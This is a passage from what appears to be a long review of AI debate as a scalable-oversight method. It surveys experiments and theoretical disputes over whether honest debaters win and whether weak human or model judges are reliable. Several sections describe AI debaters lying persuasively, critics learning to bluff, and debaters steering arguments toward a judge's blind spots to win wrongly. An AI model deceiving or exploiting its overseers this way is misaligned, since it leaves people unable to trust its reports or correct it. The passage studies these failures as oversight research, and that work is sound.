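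Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate some dishonesty from Bob because his critiques matter to them only for their effect on Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. They also say that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. In their experiments, however, an unrestricted Bob who tried to win destroyed the signal. Limiting Bob prevented this, but the limit can also stop him from explaining a subtle error that the judge would have understood with more detail.

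## Whether the honest side wins

In the mathematics experiment, critics without a word limit got better at winning and made the judge's verdicts worse. Stronger play helps the judge only if honesty is the stronger strategy, which is the assumption of an honest equilibrium. Experiments have mostly measured how often a debater with the true answer beats a debater with a false one, which is easier to observe than whether that assumption holds.

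### What an honest equilibrium requires

At an honest equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth, and neither could win more often if only they changed strategy. If the debaters speak at the same time and have the same options, each wins half the debates when both use the same strategy. Honesty is then an equilibrium exactly when no other strategy beats it more than half the time.

Irving and colleagues hoped for the stronger result that every equilibrium would be honest. This follows if every dishonest strategy wins less than half the time against the honest one. A debater facing a dishonest opponent could then win more than half the time by telling the truth, so no equilibrium would include a dishonest strategy.

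Both conditions cover every possible lie, including those nobody has thought of yet. The situation they describe is also hard to measure directly, because when both debaters are honest, they may give the same answer, and there is no dishonest side whose losses an experimenter could count.

Experimenters therefore report weaker findings. Some show that a debater assigned the true answer wins more than half the time, and others show that this share rises as the debaters improve. Even together, these findings don't imply an honest equilibrium. Suppose a study has 100 questions, and on ten of them a common misconception favours the false answer. The debater with the true answer wins 95% of the time on the other 90 questions but only 20% of the time on these ten, for an overall rate of 87.5%. With better debaters, the truth might win 99% of the time on the 90 questions and 10% on the ten, raising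 the overall rate to 90.1%. In both cases, a debater who could choose its answer would lie on the ten questions and usually win.

### Assigned sides

In the 2018 game, debaters choose their own answers, so a debater lies only if it expects to gain by lying. Most experiments instead assign one debater a false answer to defend, even when it has no real chance of winning. These cases count as wins for the honest side, although few of them would arise if debaters could choose. The lies that remain after training would be the ones that work, so a judge's average success against assigned lies probably overstates how well it would resist the lies debaters choose.

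In part of their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues let debaters choose which answer to defend, and found that debate convinced judges of wrong answers less often than consultancy did. This setup is closer to the original design, but the models still had not been trained to win debates.

Assigning sides can also make it hard to separate the effect of truth from the effect of belief, because a model that knows the right answer has to argue against its own view when it gets the false side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade better when they argue for what they believe. Some of the true side's advantage may therefore come from a model's difficulty in arguing against its beliefs, and training could remove that difficulty.

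A debater with the correct answer does not always tell the truth. Michael and colleagues describe at least one human debater who had the correct answer but lied on purpose, thinking it the better tactic. In 8% of the debates that their judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. It is convenient to call whoever has the correct answer "honest", but the theory's equilibrium concerns what debaters say as well as which answer they defend.

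### Two early experiments without a gain

Much of the evidence comes from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the texts and argue for one of two answers in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended.

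The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the text and any excerpts or arguments that came with it. Over three rounds, each worker rotated between judging with the text alone, with the text and excerpts, and with the text, excerpts and arguments, but never judged the same question under more than one condition. Judges did worst with the text alone and best with the text and excerpts. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

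The opposing arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the same group tried adding rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 16 judges had five minutes for each decision and could abstain. After reading arguments and rebuttals, they answered 72.2% of the questions correctly and 20.7% incorrectly. With only the text and excerpts, they answered 74.8% correctly and 17.5% incorrectly. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the scoring to make abstaining the better choice for judges less than 75% sure, the error rates were 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without.

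Reviewers rated the arguments for true answers higher, on average, than those for false ones, so the honest writers seem to have had an advantage that did not help the judges. But when the same judges worked without arguments, they still had the excerpts chosen by writers on both sides, so the comparison did not measure any benefit from debaters' choice of evidence. The judges could also read part of the text themselves. Neither experiment included consultancy or compared stronger debaters with weaker ones, so they provide little evidence about what happens as debaters improve.

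### Human debaters and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues withheld the text from the judge and let the judge continue the debate for as long as they wanted, deducting a little from their score for each extra round. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. After each debate, the researchers told the judge the correct answer so that judges would learn from their mistakes and the results would come as close as practical to an equilibrium between human players.

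They ran 413 sessions, with either people or GPT-4 as the experts. People did all the judging.

| Experts | Judge's accuracy in debate | Judge's accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

If the human experts were more skilled than GPT-4, then greater skill raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. Accuracy differed significantly between human debate and human consultancy (p = 0.04), but the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from either.

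GPT-4 also supplied less than half as much new quoted evidence per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. As a consultant, it was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a false answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended a true one. Michael and colleagues suggest that its lies were bad enough to give it away, while judges always had some doubt when it told the truth. Human consultants defending a false answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges were therefore less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 at least partly because people were better at deception.

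The judges had to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. The 2018 proposal would have judges punish every exposed lie, but these judges were not told to, because an honest debater might have misread the story. In practice, they usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This norm gives debaters a reason to be truthful, but it also gives a liar a reason to make the honest side look dishonest, and at least one judge was misled this way.

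To see whether better debaters would help, Michael and colleagues studied the about two dozen debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46% of them, the debater with the true answer had failed to use important evidence. More skill should prevent such mistakes. But the dishonest debaters made mistakes too, and most of those would be in the 130 or so debates that the judge got right. These are much harder to identify, because a researcher must invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there might be strong dishonest strategies that would make debate fail at equilibrium, and that their debaters may have failed to find them or given up too easily.

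### More persuasive models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied the skill of AI debaters more systematically. They used the same kind of reading question and again hid the story from the judge. Two copies of a model defended different answers for three rounds. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers sampled up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one rated most convincing by another model that also had not seen the story. They limited the length of arguments because model judges preferred longer ones, and had these judges read each debate twice, with the order of the debaters reversed the second time.

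Their tournament had 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of this selection and of revision after criticism. Each debater received separate Elo ratings for defending true and false answers. A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended true answers, and the gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When each debater argued against a copy of itself about new questions, judges reached more accurate verdicts if the debater was more persuasive. The pattern held with judge models that had played no part in selecting the arguments, which makes it less likely that the debaters were only exploiting one judge's quirks.

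The strongest setup used GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 arguments:

| Judge | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human results come from 47 questions and 21 judges, whom the researchers selected and trained. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. The human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

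In consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. This is hard to avoid because a more persuasive consultant can also convince the judge of more false answers. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time with a true answer and 40% of the time with a false one. The judge is right in 90% of the true cases and 60% of the false ones, or 75% overall if the two are equally common. If a more persuasive consultant convinces the judge 98% of the time with true answers and 80% with false ones, accuracy drops to 59%. If the consultant always convinces the judge, accuracy drops to 50%.

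Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, though it could have risen for a while if consultants had improved faster at defending the truth. They suggest that models trained to be helpful and honest already argue well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness can improve their arguments for wrong answers more. In a debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so greater skill doesn't automatically raise or lower accuracy. The rise in accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured with more skilled debaters is therefore more informative about debate than the fall in consultancy is.

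### How far the trend might go

Khan and colleagues call their result weak evidence that debate produces the truth under optimal play. Their debaters covered a limited range of skill. Most of the difference in persuasiveness came from the choice of language model, and for GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 32 arguments was no better than choosing from 16. When human judges were wrong, it was usually because the argument for the true answer was weak, often with badly chosen quotations. The researchers concluded that their debaters were far from optimal.

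The models defending false answers were probably even further from it. They often conceded, so Khan and colleagues assigned them the most plausible wrong answer. They also note that their models' training had encouraged honesty, and that debate might work less well with models inclined to deceive. The truth's rising win rate could therefore level off or reverse once training produces models that readily argue for false answers.

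Results from training debaters are mixed. When Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate stories hidden from the judge, the judge's accuracy rose a little as the debaters got better at winning, but in the mathematics experiments the critics learned to bluff. Whether training helps the honest side seems to depend on the task and the rules, and one of the rules in the reading experiments helped the honest side a great deal.

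### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues gave debaters a tool that compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues marked genuine quotations in a similar way. A dishonest debater in these experiments could leave out a passage or misinterpret it, but could not safely invent one.

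Khan and colleagues tested debates with only quotations, with only arguments, and with both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding free argument to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the debater with the false answer more. On this task, the honest side therefore owed much of its success to evidence that the judge could trust. The more persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations, so some of the upward trend may reflect skill at finding passages rather than refuting lies.

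Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a liar could make up an alternative story in which the false answer was right, and the judge would be unable to tell. They think useful forms of debate will need some equivalent of these quotations, such as experimental data for physics or simulators for mathematics.

An equivalent of verified quotes may be hard to find when the judge lacks ability rather than information. A judge who cannot follow a proof gains little from an accurate quote of one line. Khan and colleagues list among their limitations that the reading experiments did not test this kind of gap. They also mention knowledge that a model absorbed in training and cannot trace to a quotable source.

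### Whether a liar can always reply

No experiment has come close to optimal play, so the argument over what would happen there has been mostly theoretical. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, a reply the opponent can use to show the judge what is wrong with it. But good arguments might also have replies that are wrong yet persuade the judge until someone answers them.

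In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI recommends buying a kitten. The other objects that the person might have to move to an apartment that does not allow pets, and recommends bringing donuts to work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that people at work are too health-conscious for donuts. If each can always find another convincing objection, whoever speaks last wins. A debater who has run out of honest arguments is then better off continuing dishonestly, with a 50% chance of winning, than conceding.

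Demski therefore proposed scoring every statement separately and dropping the zero-sum rule. A debater gains one point for convincingly defeating the previous statement, and loses two points if the opponent then defeats the reply. If the opponent does so with probability r, replying gains 1 − 2r points on average, which is positive only when r is below one half. If the loss were one point, replying would gain 1 − r on average, which is never negative, and debaters would keep attacking whether or not they had anything true to say.

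Vojtěch Kovařík, who had studied the digit game, had already warned against abandoning the zero-sum rule. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but does better to say nothing if it means that both debaters lose.

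In the comments on Demski's post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected more generally that if every statement, true or false, has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. Honest and dishonest debaters have the same kinds of moves and the same rewards, so no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. Under Demski's rule, a lie might even go unchallenged. If the first debater opened with one, the second would concede, because a true objection would also meet a convincing reply and the second debater would lose two points.

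Shah's answer was to assume that some honest arguments have no convincing reply. If a debate is long enough to reach one, the honest debater can end on it, so honesty is the only equilibrium. If most lines of argument end this way but a few can go on forever, honesty is usually the better strategy, but a debater can sometimes lie without doing worse.

Shah spelled out the reasoning for answers that break down into a finite tree of claims. An honest first debater states the answer and the claims that support it. The opponent has to dispute one of those claims, and the first debater supports it in the same way. The dispute eventually reaches a claim the judge can check. This resembles the halving argument in the PSPACE theorem and depends on a similar rule that the opponent must pick a claim to dispute.

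Demski pointed out that without this rule the opponent can change the subject. Suppose one debater argues that 2 + 2 is 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The other replies that 2 + 3 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be one less, or 5. When challenged to find a false step in the first argument, the second debater says there must be one somewhere and demands that the first debater find the false step in the second argument. The second debater can continue that argument indefinitely by basing each false sum on another. Shah preferred rules that make each debater answer the other's argument, and suggested that a judge could follow both disputes with twice the work.

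Demski and Shah also disagreed for a time about what honest debate can be expected to find. Demski asked about a fact that no surviving evidence could establish, such as what Plato ate for lunch on a particular day. Even if the answer was fish, no debater could defend it. Shah agreed, and said the honest answer would then be that nobody can know, or that we can only guess from the typical Greek diet. In an honest equilibrium, the judge gets the best answer the debaters can justify, which may not be the true one.

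By the end, Demski conceded that the post gave little reason to prefer the new scoring rule, and agreed that honesty cannot stand out if debaters can always find a convincing reply. But Demski did not want to assume that any argument is immune to attack, since a sufficiently intelligent adversary might find a convincing objection to anything. Demski hoped instead that false objections would be much harder to find than true ones, so that training would reach honest play first. On this view, honesty's advantage depends on the debaters' limits, and very capable debaters would have no reason to prefer the truth.

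How far we can rely on that hope depends partly on how capable the debaters will be, because systems far more capable than people are the most likely to find a convincing reply to a true statement, if one exists. In August 2026, Irving, now chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution, discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky opened by saying that superalignment, the task of aligning AI far more capable than people, is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

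The upward trend that Khan and colleagues measured is compatible with both Shah's position and Demski's. If some honest arguments cannot be answered, better debaters will find them more often, and the honest side will win more debates. If false replies always exist but are hard to find, the honest side will also win more debates at first, until dishonest debaters become good enough to find those replies.

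Shah's assumption is more likely to hold in the reading task because quotations are verified, and a genuine passage that settles the question is close to an argument with no convincing reply. The physics debates, with their obfuscated arguments, look more like what Demski worries about. Michael and colleagues say that progress requires optimising debaters much more, so that dishonest ones find a winning strategy if there is one.

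## Whether the judge is reliable enough

A dishonest debater can win if it knows one kind of mistake that the judge reliably makes and steers the dispute toward it, even if it isn't good at deceiving people in general. The PSPACE theorem rules this out by assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

In the four-outcome game, one mistaken verdict made optimal play lead to the wrong answer. A judge who makes that mistake still judges the other three outcomes correctly, so they would be right 75% of the time if the players moved at random.

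A larger game gives Bob more chances to find a reply that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose Alice makes a sound argument, Bob has 100 possible replies, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge would accept at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If Bob can find such a reply whenever one exists, the judge will get most of these debates wrong despite judging 99% of replies correctly.

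Alice can protect herself if she has other sound arguments. Each has a 37% chance of containing no weak spot, so with ten to choose from she has a 99% chance of finding one that Bob cannot beat. A liar has a harder time because a false argument survives only if the judge rejects every good reply to it. Scattered errors therefore need not ruin a debate when many independent arguments support the truth. Errors with a common cause are more dangerous because they can affect all ten arguments.

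### Voting and shared errors

Irving and colleagues worried that belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's existing beliefs instead of its logic, could make judges unreliable. A debate follows a single line of argument, so one debater's rebuttal may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They proposed that if people fall below the ability threshold the theorem suggests, developers could take a majority vote among several judges, give better judges more weight, or teach people to judge better. It might also be enough to know which questions people cannot judge with confidence.

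Voting works well when judges are usually right and their errors are independent. If each of eleven judges is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

Shared errors can cancel the benefit of a majority vote even when each judge is usually right. Suppose the 70% is an average over two equally common kinds of question. Each judge is right 95% of the time on the first kind, but only 45% of the time on the second because of a common misconception. A majority of eleven judges is then almost always right on the first kind but right only 37% of the time on the second. Its overall accuracy is 68%, slightly below a single judge's 70%. If debaters can steer the dispute towards the misconception, the jury will be right only 37% of the time.

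In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk at Cambridge, Voudouris (2026) argued that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, also said that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify biases that the jurors share. In a related 2026 paper, Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for solutions to judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, that paper argues that a judge must be robust in the worst case, across all the claims a debater could lead the judge to, and not just on average.

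Shared error has many possible sources. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists cognitive biases, limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of the human judgements on which AI training depends.

Replacing human judges with AI might increase the overlap in their errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing safety research may produce more correlated outputs than people do, because the agents share weights, data and training methods. The same concern applies to a jury of copies of one model.

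### Rules that allow for mistakes

Irving returned to the problem in May 2025, in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. The value of ε depends on a distribution that specifies how often each question comes up.

Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of the distribution. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the human answer with his own. Alice therefore has to plan for errors where they would hurt her most. If her case depends on whether one medical trial was properly randomised, Bob can choose that question and win. She does better with several lines of evidence, provided Bob's set cannot cover them all. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that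 is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. Like the prover-estimator game, these rules favour claims with many supports.

A commenter pointed out that on a narrow subject, all the relevant questions may make up less than ε of the distribution. Bob could then rewrite every relevant answer, and Alice would lose the debate no matter how much evidence she had. The commenter gave the example of a debate about whether a particular program ever stops. Questions about that program are a tiny fraction of questions about all possible programs.

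The judge's error rate also depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people answer 999 out of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly. Trained debaters might learn to end every debate on the kind that people get wrong, so the judge would always be wrong despite being accurate on ordinary questions. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe which questions those are, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

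Bob also cannot write out his set, because there are too many possible questions. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Cliff says whether to reject each question and returns to his saved state after every answer, so he cannot adapt to the debate. Sampling questions from the distribution shows whether he rejects too many. However, Cliff may need to have thought through much of the debate in advance.

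Choosing ε is also hard, because checking human answers requires knowing the right ones. A reply under the post suggests comparing ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams that take more time, in cases where those teams are more accurate. Another option is to raise ε until debate stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. But developers would then learn only how much protection against error they can have while debate still makes useful progress, which may be less than they need.

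### Weak models judging strong ones

Most experiments measure whether debate helps existing judges, without changing the rules to allow for mistakes. The most relevant are those with a capability gap, where the judge cannot succeed just by recognising a decisive quotation.

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and compared four judges. All these models are now several generations old. On text questions with no hidden article, the results did not simply improve with the strength of the judge:

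| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | lower |
| GPT-3.5 | higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | lower |

Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. Their conclusion that debate brings little or no benefit unless the debaters can read an article the judge can't therefore rests mainly on the two judges of intermediate strength. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or reduced accuracy. The researchers suspected that weak judges who did this relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. They also noted that models have more practice at answering questions than at judging debates,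 so training them as judges might help.

In another part of the study, one debater or a lone consultant argued for the answer the model preferred. On the text questions, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges who heard only a consultant accepted wrong answers about as readily as right ones. When there was an opponent, judges were somewhat less likely to accept right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones.

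Overall accuracy can hide this improvement, because a judge who accepted every answer would be right 84% of the time while rewarding wrong answers as much as right ones.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set. One copy of a model proposed a solution and defended it. Another copy stated whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first copy defended its solution and there was no second copy.

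The researchers measured the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. For each group, F1 combines the share of its solutions that the judge recognises and the share of solutions the judge places in the group that belong there. Like the correlation in the Google DeepMind experiment, macro-F1 penalises a judge who accepts every solution. If 75% of solutions are correct, that judge scores only about 43%.

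| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
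| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The 14-point gain on programming depended partly on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge's performance without a critic improved, and the gain fell to 7.3 points. The researchers treat 7.3 as the more robust estimate for that pair. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler wording, so those gains might shrink too.

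Where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same. The extra computation does not seem to explain this, because on the programming problems the judge still did worse than with debate when a second independent consultant replaced the critic.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Of the two pairs that gained nothing, one had a critic slightly worse than the judge at this, and the other had a critic only 0.7 points better. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

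The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims. If a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, the judge should work out what the program does with that input. The researchers looked for such checking in transcripts of correct verdicts. In the three pairs that benefited, they found it in 78–100% of the verdicts reviewed. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the rate was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. Qwen3-4B also checked less when there was a critic. Both judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing it.

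These conditions fit all five pairs, but the two pairs without a gain failed both. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a careful judge would benefit from a mediocre critic, or a careless judge from an excellent one. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because they tested so few pairs.

In the successful pairs, the judge became about as good as the critic, with a macro-F1 score within 3 points of the critic's. But the critic was free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. The experiment therefore tests whether a weak judge can use a stronger model's help when that help is aimed mostly at accuracy. A judge used in training would also have to resist critics that learn to exploit its mistakes, as critics did in the mathematics experiments.

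A wider capability gap can give the critic more to offer, but it also gives a dishonest debater more room to mislead the judge. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compares debate with three other oversight games, involving the party game Mafia, back doors in code, and wargames. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a fixed gap in Elo rating, but every game's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger. The paper also considers nested oversight, in which each model supervises a stronger one. Failures accumulate in such a chain. If each of five steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

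### Judges who start with a false belief

Two studies have tested whether debate can overcome what judges already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change and grouped judges by whether their beliefs were mainstream or skeptical. Debate did better than consultancy there, according to Carro and colleagues, who compare the results with their own. Model judges with human-like personas were more accurate than either people or models without personas.

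Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and exoplanets, so that people's beliefs would be weaker. They first asked each participant about a general claim, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Then they asked a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. A person who thinks such aircraft never existed is more likely to choose the false answer, that the United States only funded research. The participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and answered again.

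The study included 507 people in five conditions. In two of these, with more than 100 people each, participants also discussed the question after reading the debate. The other three were smaller:

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, then the same question again | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

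Only the first condition shows a significant gain (p = 0.028). The result depends on the 23 people who changed their answers, 19 from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Most of the corrections came from people who started with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong answer after the debate.

The group that gained had also started about ten points below the other two, so it had more errors to correct. After the debate, 53 of its 92 members were right, compared with about 46 expected from guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs than that people who read a debate are reliable judges.

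Consultancy led 16 people to switch to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. After a debate on the same question, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

Judges' confidence after a debate was somewhat informative about their accuracy. In a larger sample that combined this group with people from the discussion conditions, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85, but only 28% of answers were that confident. This gives some support to the 2018 suggestion of relying on people only where they can judge confidently, although a quarter of the confident answers were wrong.

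### What happened with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models. Each model saw each debate twice, with the debaters in a different order, for up to 200 verdicts per model. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.068). Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not change significantly. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about as accurate as guessing.

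*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares people and models that started in very different positions. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little to correct. Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often after debates that seemed to mislead it than people were after debates that helped them.

To make the starting positions more alike, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the narrower questions rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers instructed the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if given strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the first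 instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak, as the 2024 results also hinted. They call this interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly, and people differ from language models in other ways too.

### Juries in practice

The same study is an early test of voting. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. Before the debate, 43.1% of the groups had a majority for the right answer, and afterwards 62.5% did (p = 0.028). Giving confident members more weight raised the share after the debate to 65.3%. For comparison, three judges who are each right 60% of the time and err independently have a correct majority 65% of the time.

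Shared beliefs also affected the results. After a debate, groups were right 83.3% of the time when most members held the true general belief, but only 41.7% of the time, up from 19.4%, when most held the false one. On subjects where most people share a misconception, nearly every jury would have a majority that held the false belief.

Talking in small groups after reading a debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it.

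The researchers then built juries from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with the true general belief and some with the false one. Equal numbers of juries had true and false majorities, so a vote that kept the majority's view would be right about half the time. Voting after a debate was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. The difference was not significant. When the researchers required a jury to agree, discussion reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

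In panels of three with no such requirement, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Panels that combined several models showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). But the judges in mixed panels also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personas was responsible.

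### The missing threshold

Irving and colleagues inferred in 2018 that there is a threshold of judge performance, but nobody has found where it lies. The theorem does not give a figure because it assumes a judge who makes no errors and whose rules suit the problem.

The threshold also cannot be a percentage of correct verdicts. In the four-outcome game, a judge with one mistaken verdict judges 75% of outcomes correctly but always leads good players to the wrong answer. A judge that makes more mistakes might still reach the truth if they are scattered or occur where no debater can lead the dispute. Whether a judge is reliable enough depends on which mistakes the debaters can find and use, and that depends on their skill, the subject and the rules as well as on the judge.

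To look for a threshold on one kind of task, researchers would need to train debaters against a range of judges, from weak to strong, for long enough to discover each judge's weaknesses. They could then see how strong a judge must be before honest debaters start to win. The studies by Kenton, Elasky and Carro compared several judges but only prompted their debaters, without training them. The 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind trained its debaters, but against a single judge model, and the debaters still found ways to influence it other than good mathematics.

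There is no comparable training experiment with human judges. A judge who was reliable against one generation of debaters could still fail against the next, if stronger debaters found mistakes the judge makes that weaker ones had missed.

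## Whether longer debates add power

In the PSPACE theorem, a weak judge can decide hard questions because the debate is long. Each additional message lets the judge decide questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and reaching all of PSPACE requires the number of messages to grow with the size of the question. If something similar holds in practice, judges should get some questions wrong after a short debate but right after a longer one.

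### Where the tested formats stand

By analogy with the theorem, the usual experimental formats occupy the lowest levels:

| What the judge reads | What the format can settle | Level |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | whether some answer convinces the judge | NP |
| An answer and a critique | whether some answer survives every critique | second |
| An answer, a critique and a rebuttal | whether some answer has a rebuttal to every critique | third |

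The experiments match the PSPACE theorem only loosely, because real debaters and judges fall short of its assumptions. In many experiments the debaters also speak simultaneously, so their opening speeches don't respond to each other. The comparisons below use a fixed number of rounds, six at most, whereas the theorem lets the number grow with the size of the problem.

Several experiments cannot isolate the effect of debate length. Carro and colleagues gave every debater three turns. Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop, so harder questions probably led to longer debates. In the digit game, the honest player won more often with six pixels than with four, but the judge also did better with six random pixels than with four.

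### Prompted debaters

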